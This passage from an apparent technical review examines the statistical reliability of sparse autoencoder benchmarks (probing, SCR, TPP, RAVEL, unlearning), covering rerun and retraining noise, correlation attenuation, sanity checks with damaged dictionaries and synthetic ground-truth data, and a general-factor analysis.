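A rho based on four dictionaries is very imprecise. Its standard deviation is 0.58 when the rankings are unrelated. For 15 items, the standard deviation would be about 0.27, according to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), a study of language models. The paper also repeats earlier advice to use at least ten models when measuring how well benchmarks agree.

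In the audit's Matryoshka panel, the rankings from probing with one latent and with ten have a rho of −0.4, although both use the same texts. SCR with 100 latents similarly disagrees with SCR at 2, 10 and 500 latents. But the panel has only four SAEs, and nine of their 24 possible orders give a rho of −0.4 or lower, so these results could easily be chance. Averaging over many pairs of scores reduces this noise less than it might seem to, because every pair ranks the same four SAEs.

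### Noise from rerunning a test

A new random seed can change which texts a test samples, how its classifiers train and, for automated interpretability, which latents it examines. To measure the effect, Chanin ran each test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs that are each scored once is

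$$|\Delta|^* = t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s = 3.93\,s$$

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and the factor *t* accounts for the uncertainty in estimating *s* from five runs. Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this threshold about 5% of the time. Running the test three times on each SAE and averaging the results would reduce the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3.

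| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

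For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

RAVEL's score is much less noisy than its two sub-scores, cause and isolation, because their errors cancel almost exactly when averaged. The sub-scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it is only 0.001. The errors probably cancel because a mask that swaps more latents changes more of the answers it is meant to change, but also more of those it is meant to leave alone.

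The difference between the two one-latent probing tests may come mostly from the number of datasets. If errors were independent across datasets, using 113 datasets instead of five would by itself cut the standard deviation from 0.009 to about 0.002.

How much noise affects a ranking depends on how far apart the dictionaries' scores are. For a realistic spread, the next table uses Ghosh and colleagues' results for the five wide dictionaries whose scores appeared earlier: BatchTopK at an L0 near 80, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka at L0s near 80 and 160. The noise figures come from Chanin's reruns, which used an SAE of similar width at the same layer.

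| Test | Standard deviation among the five | Standard deviation between reruns | Share of variance due to rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.029 | 0.009 | 9% |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.084 | 0.008 | 1% |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.055 | 0.016 | 8% |
| RAVEL | 0.022 | 0.001 | Less than 1% |

Rerun noise therefore seems too small to change correlations much across dictionaries this different. The TPP figure is the least certain, because the noise varies so much between SAEs. With 20 latents switched off, the standard deviation was 0.021 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents but only 0.001 for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Chanin describes the variation between SAEs as roughly twofold at most, which fits SCR with 10 latents but not TPP with 20.

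Rerunning a test with the same settings also misses differences between studies. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues produced automated interpretability scores with four scoring methods and two language models. They found that the scores do not reliably reflect stable properties of the latents, because the scores also depend on choices in the evaluation procedure. Two studies that use different procedures could therefore disagree about interpretability more than Chanin's reruns suggest.

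### Noise from retraining a dictionary

Retraining an SAE with a new seed changes some of its latents, so even a perfectly repeatable test can give a different result. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that training runs with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. The mismatch can be far worse when training is short. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions across seeds is within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries.

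To measure how this affects scores, Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka designs with three seeds and scored them at several checkpoints. The variance of each score then has three parts: differences between designs, between seeds of the same design, and between checkpoints of the same run. The last column of the table gives the average rho between different seeds' rankings of the four designs.

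| Test | Design | Seed | Checkpoint | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% | 1.00 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% | 0.67 |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% | 0.20 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% | −0.20 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% | −0.20 |
| Probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% | −0.33 |

Some of the variance between checkpoints comes from real improvement during training, especially for squared error. For one-latent probing, though, the choice of seed accounts for 14 times as much variance as the choice of design. If the scores were pure noise, the design's share of the variance would be above 20% in fewer than one in a thousand cases. Only seven of the 34 scores had a share above 20%: four basic measures, RAVEL, and sae-probes with one and with five latents.

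For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, each of the three seeds produced a different best design. Someone who trained each design once and reported the winner on one of these scores would have been reporting a nearly random result. However, the count of nine isn't extra evidence of noise, because completely random winners would differ across all three seeds on about 38% of scores, and nine of 34 is 26%.

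The two kinds of noise differ greatly on RAVEL. Rerunning it on the same SAE barely changes the score, but its rankings of the four designs correlate at only 0.20 between seeds. Another study retrained one design five times and found a standard deviation of 0.009, about nine times RAVEL's rerun noise.

These agreement figures are rough. Even if the rankings of four designs were unrelated, their average agreement over three pairs of seeds would have a standard deviation of 0.33. In the sae-probes results, for example, agreement is 0.67 with one latent and with five, but −0.07 with two, and there is no obvious reason for it to be so much lower with two.

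### How noise weakens a correlation

Random error in a test increases the spread of its scores without adding anything that the scores have in common with those of another test. It therefore pulls the correlation towards zero. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variance in each test's scores that is not noise. A researcher can estimate a test's reliability from the correlation between two repetitions of it. The formula was derived for ordinary correlations. *The reliability paradox*, a study of psychological tests, applies it to Spearman's rho, although it is a rough approximation with only four items.

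For the question of which design is best, the agreement between seeds can serve as the reliability. It is 0.67 for one-latent sae-probes and 0.20 for RAVEL, so the square root of the product is

$$\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.20} \approx 0.37$$

If retraining affects the two scores independently, we would expect an observed correlation of only about 0.37 even if the true order of the four designs were the same on both tests. A true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.18, which is too small to distinguish from zero with four designs.

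Psychologists face the same problem with tests of inhibition, the ability to suppress an automatic response. People's scores on different inhibition tests correlate weakly, which could mean that inhibition is several separate abilities or that noise in the scores hides a stronger correlation. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) gives an example with realistic noise levels in which a true correlation of 0.78 appears as 0.33.

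Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula corrects for noise, but the result is unstable when the reliabilities are low, because they are also estimates and small errors in them then have large effects. When Rouder and colleagues simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. Corrections based on four SAEs and three seeds would probably be even less stable.

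The correction can't be applied to SCR with 10 latents, because its agreement between seeds is −0.20. The correction treats this agreement as a share of variance, which can't be negative, and multiplying it by another test's positive reliability would put a negative number under the square root. *Reduced changes in protein compared to mRNA levels across non-proliferating tissues*, which uses a version of this correction on gene data, explicitly assumes that all the correlations involved are positive. If SCR's true reliability is near zero, about half of all estimates will be negative, so the −0.20 does not mean that SCR reverses its ranking with each new seed. In that case, SCR's ranking of these four designs contains almost no information, and its true agreement with other tests is unknown rather than low.

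Agreement between seeds is low for other scores too. Chanin lists it for 28 scores, excluding the six basic measures, and the average is 0.09. Repeating a test on retrained SAEs therefore typically gives about as little agreement as comparing different tests in this panel, where the average is 0.08. The two averages cover somewhat different sets of scores, but they are close enough that the 0.08 is poor evidence that the tests favor different designs.

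### Errors that two tests share

The attenuation formula requires the errors in the two tests to be independent. The 0.08 doesn't fully meet this condition, because Chanin calculated it from a single seed, so every test scored the same four trained SAEs. If one of them happened to learn an especially good latent for French, every test that depends on recognising French should reward it. That would be a real advantage when comparing the four trained SAEs, but noise when comparing their designs, since the next training run might not produce such a latent.

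When choosing among SAEs that are already trained, the only noise that matters is the variation from rerunning a test on the same SAE, which is small for RAVEL and sae-probes. Retraining noise therefore can't explain a low correlation between those two tests on the same SAEs. A low correlation could still be due to chance, because there are only four SAEs, or the tests could be measuring different things.

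Shared errors can also make two tests look more similar than they are. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation*, extended the attenuation formula to cover them. If both tests have the same amount of noise, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}} \pm \gamma^2}{1 + \xi^2 + \gamma^2}$$

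where $\xi^2$ is the variance of the independent error and $\gamma^2$ that of the shared error, both relative to the variance of the true scores. The sign is positive if the shared error moves both scores the same way and negative if it moves them in opposite directions. Take two tests that are truly unrelated and have no independent error. If the shared error varies as much as the true scores do, their observed correlation will be 0.5 or −0.5. Unlike independent error, shared error can even reverse the sign of a correlation.

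SCR and TPP could share errors because both use biographies and Amazon reviews from the same sources. In the study of 90 SAEs, steering and interpretability scores could also share errors because both came from the same 100 randomly chosen latents. If an SAE's sample happened to include many clear and effective latents, both of its scores would be too high.

Chanin's reruns suggest how large this sampling error is for interpretability. The standard deviation was 0.004 when each run drew a new sample of 1,000 latents and 0.002 when every run used the same 1,000. The choice of latents therefore contributes about 0.0035, and with 100 latents it would contribute about √10 times as much, or 0.011. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for steering, so it is unclear how much of the tau of 0.30 between interpretability and steering comes from shared sampling error. Independent noise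 in the two scores would instead have made the tau too low.

### Why similar dictionaries agree less

Correlations also shrink when the items being compared are too alike, an effect called range restriction. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes the usual example. Employers can rate the performance only of people they hired, whose test scores probably vary less than those of all the applicants. If the standard deviation of their scores is half that of the applicants' scores, correcting for this roughly doubles the correlation.

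If *u* is the ratio of the narrower spread to the wider one, and everything else that affects the scores stays the same, a correlation *r* becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

Range restriction alone would reduce the correlation from 0.44 in the mixed panel to 0.08 in the Matryoshka panel only if *u* were about 0.16, meaning that the Matryoshka SAEs vary about a sixth as much as those in the mixed panel. Chanin doesn't report the two spreads side by side. That ratio is conceivable, since the SAEs in the mixed panel differ in architecture and K, while the Matryoshka SAEs differ only in how many random widths each training step used.

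Range restriction weakens a correlation only if something besides the shared property affects the scores. Two tests that measured the same property perfectly would rank even nearly identical dictionaries the same way. In practice, every score contains some noise, and tests of different concepts depend on somewhat different latents. As dictionaries become more alike in the shared property, these other influences account for a larger share of the remaining differences in their scores.

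A narrower range of true differences also lowers a test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.8, true differences account for 80% of the variance in scores and noise for 20%. Halving the spread of the true differences cuts their variance to a quarter, from 80 to 20, while the noise stays at 20. True differences then account for half of the variance, so the reliability of the same test falls to 0.5.

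In Ghosh and colleagues' results, for example, rerun noise makes up an estimated 8% of the variance in TPP among the five wide dictionaries. Removing the two Matryoshka SAEs leaves three dictionaries and lowers the standard deviation from 0.055 to 0.019, so the same noise would make up about 70% of the variance. Three dictionaries are too few for a precise figure, but the larger share of noise probably helps explain why the agreement between SCR and TPP in the full panel of 12 nearly disappears without the Matryoshka SAEs.

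The low agreement in the Matryoshka panel therefore doesn't show that the tests are unrelated in general. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it predicts the order of merit among those who passed. But someone choosing between four variants of one design needs to know how well the tests agree on such variants, so the low agreement is a real problem for them, whether or not it comes from noise.

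### Which correlations noise can explain

Noise and a narrow range could explain all of the disagreement about the four Matryoshka designs. Most of the tests rank the designs differently from one seed to the next, so two of them would probably correlate weakly even if they measured the same properties. The 0.44 in the mixed panel probably also understates the true agreement, unless shared errors have raised it. But Chanin trained each of those SAEs with only one seed, so there is no way to estimate the correction.

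Noise explains much less of the disagreement in Ghosh and colleagues' panel of 12. Using the shares of variance in the table above, correcting for rerun noise would raise the rho between SCR and TPP from 0.61 to 0.64, and between probing and TPP from 0.46 to 0.50. These corrections are approximate because the noise was estimated from a different SAE and the spread from five of the 12 dictionaries.

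Retraining noise might matter somewhat more. A standard deviation of 0.009 would account for about a sixth of the variance in RAVEL scores among the five wide dictionaries. If retraining added a similar share of noise to each test, independently of the others, the agreement of 0.61 would imply a true agreement between designs of about 0.73, and the 0.30 between TPP and RAVEL would imply about 0.36. Noise this large makes moderate agreement look weaker than it is, but it wouldn't hide strong agreement.

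Noise is even less able to explain strong negative correlations. Independent noise pulls any correlation towards zero, so the rho of −0.87 between TPP and unlearning in that panel would tend to understate how strongly the two tasks disagree. Nobody has published rerun noise for unlearning, but the formula limits how large it can be. An observed correlation of −0.87 requires the product of the two tests' reliabilities to be at least 0.87², or 0.76, so each reliability must be at least 0.76 across these 12 dictionaries.

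That limit treats the −0.87 as exact, although a sample of 12 closely related dictionaries can produce a more extreme correlation than the true one. But RAVEL and unlearning are also negatively correlated across SAEBench's much larger set of Gemma dictionaries, where chance is a far less plausible explanation.

Shared error could create a negative correlation if the same accident raised one score and lowered the other. This is unlikely when TPP and unlearning are rerun, because they use different texts and procedures. It could happen in training, for example if a seed made latents fire more often, which might help on TPP and hurt on unlearning. But the firing rate would then be a real property of the trained dictionary, and the two tasks would really disagree about whether it was an improvement.

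## Tests on dictionaries whose quality is known

When two tasks rank dictionaries differently, the correlation between them doesn't show which ranking is right, or whether either one is. Repeating the tasks doesn't show this either, because a test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. To find out, researchers need dictionaries whose quality they already know, which they can get by deliberately damaging a working SAE or by training SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose.

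### Damaged dictionaries

Chanin made one damaged dictionary by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE. Chanin also made a version of that SAE with random weights and a firing threshold that keeps L0 at about 125, as in the original. The scores below are averages over three runs of a shortened SAEBench.

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
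| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three tests ignore the decoder, so only the random weights lower their scores. Even with random weights, the probing score is surprisingly high, at about 0.74. Guessing would score about 0.5, so random weights keep roughly two thirds of the original's advantage over guessing. Each random latent responds to an arbitrary mixture of the activation's entries. With 16,384 latents, a few will happen to fire more on French text than on other text, and the test uses labelled examples to find them. The useful range of the probing score therefore starts at about 0.74 instead of 0.5, and the interpretability score has a similar floor.

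RAVEL and SCR clearly detect both kinds of damage. The evidence that TPP does too is weaker than the table suggests, because the original's score of 0.046 has a standard deviation of 0.029 across the three runs.

### Dictionaries with one random half

A fully random SAE is easy to beat because nothing in it has adapted to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set a harder comparison by keeping either the encoder weights or the decoder directions at or near their random starting values and training the rest, which could then learn to compensate. A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random directions and learns when to use them. A frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder weights and learns only its firing thresholds and decoder directions. A soft-frozen SAE learns its decoder directions too, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at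 least 0.8 to its starting direction.

The soft-frozen version was based on an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of training, most of a JumpReLU SAE's directions had barely moved, yet the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end.

Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on one-latent probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. However, these figures use whichever baseline did best on each test. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

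| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline comes close to the trained SAE on both tasks. The frozen decoder is the best of the three baselines on probing and the worst on RAVEL. Spearman's rho between one-latent probing and RAVEL across these four SAEs is exactly zero. Four SAEs are too few to show that the tasks are unrelated, but the pattern makes sense because probing doesn't use the decoder, so a random decoder can't lower the probing score.

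The soft-frozen SAE's success on RAVEL is also less strange than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees from its starting position. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to any particular feature, but turning it 37 degrees towards the feature can raise their cosine similarity to 0.6. The direction is then partly random and partly learned. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but it may not need to be that close to be useful.

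They also tried tighter limits. The RAVEL score was 0.728 with a limit of 0.8, 0.712 with 0.9 and 0.681 with 0.95, but only 0.562 when the same kind of random directions could not move. At 0.95, a direction's similarity to a feature can reach only about 0.3. A small amount of learning therefore raises the RAVEL score a lot, which is a weakness if a high score is meant to show that the dictionary has found the model's features. But completely random directions score little better than making no edit, which gets about 0.5.

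Results from other models and layers add little for RAVEL. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53, so a near-trivial baseline could match them. On one-latent probing, the gap between trained SAEs and baselines is sometimes wider at these layers than at layer 12. For example, the trained JumpReLU SAE at layer 19 scored 0.813, and its best baseline scored 0.736.

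Across all settings, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that trained SAEs and baselines perform equally well. Overall, a large part of a good probing or interpretability score seems to require little learning, though trained SAEs usually still do better. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs, and they recommend training the three baselines alongside any new architecture. They did not run SCR or TPP.

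### Artificial data and two truth scores

Damaging a dictionary shows whether a test can tell a working dictionary from a broken one. People choosing a dictionary usually need to compare several that work, and it is harder to check whether a test ranks those correctly without knowing the model's real features. *SynthSAEBench* provides artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. It arranges 10,880 of them in 128 family trees to make the data resemble a language model's activations. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and two children of the same parent are never active together. A few features are common and most are rare, with an average of 34 active at once.

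Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five architectures at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, so it can't have one for every feature. Chanin assumed that the SAEs would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

Two scores compare each SAE with the truth. The direction score pairs every latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs. If $w_j$ is the direction of latent *j*, $d_{i(j)}$ that of its paired feature, and both have length 1, the score for *L* latents is

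$$\text{Direction} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \left|\,w_j \cdot d_{i(j)}\right|$$

The firing score measures whether latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. Precision (*P*) is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is active, and recall (*R*) is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The score is the average over latents of

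$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 gets 0.72. A perfect dictionary scores 1 on both measures.

Even when the true features are known, the best level of sparsity depends on which of the two scores is used. As L0 rises, latents detect more of their features' occurrences but also fire more often when those features are absent. The firing score fell steadily with L0 in four of the five architectures and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 in Matryoshka SAEs. The direction score rose slightly or levelled off as L0 increased.

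Some results from real models also appear on the artificial data. Matryoshka SAEs had the best direction and firing scores in *SynthSAEBench* despite reconstructing poorly, and they also led on several SAEBench tasks in Gemma 2 2B. Their best firing score was about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on labeled activations reached 0.974. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but poor direction and firing scores.

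However, Korznikov and colleagues got a very different ranking from the same artificial data. With a K of 20, their TopK SAE had an average similarity to the true features of 0.64, while their Matryoshka SAE had the lowest of four architectures, at 0.31. They used their own training settings and a similarity measure that does not require each latent to match a different true feature. So even when the true features are known, which architecture is best can depend on the training settings and the similarity measure.

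### How well the tasks track the truth

Chanin built artificial versions of three tasks. The probing task is to detect whether a particular feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", is active. The combinations imitate human concepts that a model may not represent as a single feature. TPP uses groups of four sibling features in place of professions. SCR uses pairs of features from different family trees, one as the wanted concept and the other as the unwanted cue. The table gives Spearman's rho between each task's score and the truth scores across the 35 SAEs, for features the SAEs should have learned.

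| Task | Latents | Rho with direction score | Rho with firing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | 100 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing does best overall, but the 0.87 is for combinations with 16 latents, while SAEBench's main results use one latent. With 16 latents, the test on single features is too easy, since almost every SAE scored above 0.99 even though their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

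TPP with 10 latents is unrelated to the direction score, and SAEs with good firing scores get lower TPP scores. Sparsity may account for part of this, because TPP scores tend to rise with L0 on real models, and a higher L0 lowers the firing score while leaving the direction score the same or slightly better. TPP also failed a control that used features too rare for the SAEs to have learned. Scores on these features should not depend on the dictionary's quality, but TPP's rho with the direction score was 0.42 with 10 latents and 0.75 with 100.

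SCR with 10 latents tracks the two truth scores about as well as one-latent probing does, but its rho with the direction score is already −0.31 with 50 latents and falls to −0.64 with 500. Karvonen and colleagues found on real models that comparisons between architectures hold from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500, so they would not recommend using 500 either.

These figures show that probing and SCR can agree or disagree on the same 35 dictionaries, depending on how many latents SCR switches off. Both tasks have a known correlation with the direction score, which limits the possible correlation between them, as it did earlier for RAVEL and unlearning. Probing for combinations with 16 latents has a correlation of 0.87 with the direction score. Its correlation with SCR must therefore be between about 0.19 and 0.94 when SCR switches off 10 latents, and between about −0.94 and −0.18 when SCR switches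 off 500. These limits are approximate because Chanin averaged each rho over three sets of tasks.

Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, which has the 4,096 most common features as its directions and their exact values as its latents. SCR with 10 latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents to represent the unwanted cue, so the others that the test switches off may be features the classifier needs. Switching off 500 would remove far more useful features, which could also explain why better dictionaries score worse at that setting. If so, SCR could be improved by switching off only as many latents as each dictionary needs to represent the cue.

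Another of Chanin's criticisms, that SCR is unreliable, is less convincing. The evidence is that the rho between SCR and the direction score was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10 on three altered versions of the artificial data. But each figure comes from only five SAEs, and the standard deviation of rho for five unrelated items is 0.5. The rho for single-feature probing varied just as much on the same data, at 0.90, 0.00 and 1.00.

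### Scores that fall during training

Training a dictionary longer should make it better, or at least not worse. Karvonen and colleagues scored TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points in training, up to 500 million tokens. Many scores reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and then improved slowly.

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for three times as long and found that some SCR and TPP scores fell. TPP fell in all four SAEs with 50 or more latents switched off, but rose in all four with 10 or fewer switched off. SCR with 10 latents fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or by about 0.09 and 0.05 over the period Chanin analysed. Both falls exceed the smallest reliable difference for this test, about 0.03. Probing, RAVEL and automated interpretability scores rose over the same period.

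Chanin regards a falling score as a clear warning sign, since it implies that less training produces a better dictionary. This assumes that more training improves everything a dictionary does, but training can also split or absorb general concepts. An SAE could become more accurate overall while its information about gender spreads over more latents, and the drop in SCR would then be correct.

Ghosh and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since more training data lowered SCR in their wide BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs but not in the Matryoshka SAE. Likewise, in Chanin's panel, SCR with 10 latents fell only in the BatchTopK SAEs. Scores rose on probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because the first two don't use the decoder and better reconstruction raises RAVEL scores. Tracking the truth scores during training on artificial data would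 be a better check, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Dictionaries for a model that has learned nothing

Another check is to train a normal SAE on a model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about language, though its activations still depend on the words in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that SAEs for random and trained models had similarly interpretable latents. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports the same for many settings across a wide range of Pythia models.

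Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with some SAEBench tests, using TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-1B. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on probing and SCR and slightly better on automated interpretability, but the SAEs for the random model scored higher on TPP.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that TPP is meant to compare dictionaries for the same model. It measures how much a classifier's accuracy drops, and classifiers on a random model start from a lower accuracy. In their probing tasks, for example, a classifier using the whole activation vector was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

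This is a good reason not to compare the scores directly, but it doesn't explain why the random model scores higher. A classifier that starts at 84% can lose at most 34 percentage points before it is guessing, compared with 44 points for one that starts at 94%, so a lower starting point should make a high TPP score harder to get.

The difference may instead come from how each model represents a profession. In a random model, the evidence that someone is a dentist may be little more than words such as "teeth" and "dental". If each word has its own latent, switching off 20 latents could remove nearly all of the evidence without affecting the other professions. A trained model could combine many clues and store the result in several places, making it harder to remove. TPP would then partly measure how simply the model represents a concept. People normally use TPP to compare dictionaries for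 the same model, and this would not necessarily distort those comparisons.

### Whether to drop SCR and TPP

Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, recommends that people stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is stronger. With 10 latents, its scores are very small and noisy, and they don't track the direction score. With 50 or more, they fall during training.

For SCR, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that tests should avoid switching off 50 or more latents. With 10 switched off, SCR tracks both truth scores on the main artificial dataset and clearly detects a shuffled decoder, which probing cannot do. With 20, the number SAEBench uses for its main results, its correlation with the direction score is still positive. SCR remains too noisy to compare very similar dictionaries, and a higher score does not always indicate a better dictionary, since the perfect dictionary scores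 low.

Dropping both tests would also leave RAVEL as the only decoder-dependent test among the six that Chanin audited. The audited version of RAVEL works only with Gemma 2 2B. The other remaining tests would favour dictionaries that detect concepts well, whether or not anyone could use them to change a model's behaviour.

TPP or SCR could work better or worse on a language model than on this artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is a linear direction, and its designers had to guess how many features there are and how strongly they are related. They intend it to complement tests on real models, not replace them. Chanin's version of SCR also pairs features from separate family trees, whereas gender and profession are related in real text and probably in the model as well.

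RAVEL, unlearning and steering have not been checked in the same way. RAVEL needs a model that can answer questions about cities and people, but the artificial data consists only of activation vectors. Chanin did not test unlearning, and left out steering because AxBench is a general steering benchmark rather than a test of SAEs. That these three tasks have not failed on artificial data is therefore no reason to trust them more than SCR or TPP. Testing them on such data would require an artificial model that turns known features into answers or text.

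## What weak correlations say about a general quality factor

Psychologists have debated for more than a century whether a single general factor explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The mathematics they developed also applies to dictionaries. It shows that a real general quality factor can produce weak correlations between tasks, and that strong correlations can arise without one.

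### The one-factor model

The idea of a general factor dates from 1904. In *General Intelligence*, Spearman compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling two similar tones apart. All 15 correlations were positive, averaging 0.61, and each of the other five measures correlated most strongly with classics. Spearman concluded that the abilities all drew on one common function, to different degrees.

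For dictionaries, the model says that a dictionary's score on task *t* is

$$z_t = \lambda_t\, g + e_t$$

Here *g* is the dictionary's general quality and $\lambda_t$ is the task's loading, which is how strongly the score depends on *g*. Everything else that affects the score, including noise, is in $e_t$. Both *g* and the scores are on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the $e_t$ of different tasks are unrelated, *g* is the only thing that two tasks share, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, as Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, explains:

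$$r_{tu} = \lambda_t\,\lambda_u$$

Take five imaginary tasks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.35:

| | B (0.8) | C (0.7) | D (0.6) | E (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.315 |
| B (0.8) | | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| C (0.7) | | | 0.42 | 0.245 |
| D (0.6) | | | | 0.21 |

Task E has a correlation of only 0.21 with task D, even though quality affects both. The model also predicts that A's correlations with C, D and E are all 1.125 times B's, because 0.9/0.8 is 1.125. Researchers can check for this kind of proportionality without knowing the loadings, and Spearman's data came fairly close to it.

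The average correlation in the table is 0.44, the same as in Chanin's panel of very different SAEs. A common way to summarise such a table is the share of variance in the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the dictionaries. If all the correlations among *n* tasks equal $\bar r$ and are not negative, that share is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}{n}$$

When five tasks have an average pairwise correlation of 0.44, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance. When the average is 0.08, as it is among Chanin's similar Matryoshka SAEs, it explains 26%. That is close to the 20% it would explain if the tasks were completely uncorrelated and had no common factor.

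These percentages are only illustrations, because Chanin's averages cover many versions of several tests and no published table covers all five kinds of task. With only four dictionaries, the first component's share couldn't be as low as 26%. The scores of four dictionaries can differ from their average in only three independent ways, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance, even if the tasks are unrelated.

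### A large first component that is not general quality

The nearest thing to a real example is the set of correlations calculated earlier from Ghosh and colleagues' 12 dictionaries, which covers five SAEBench tasks but not steering. Its first two components hold 89% of the variance. The table shows how each task correlates with them:

| Component | Share of variance | Probing | SCR | TPP | RAVEL | Unlearning |
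|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.81 | −0.22 | −0.89 |
| Second | 28% | −0.39 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.93 | −0.28 |

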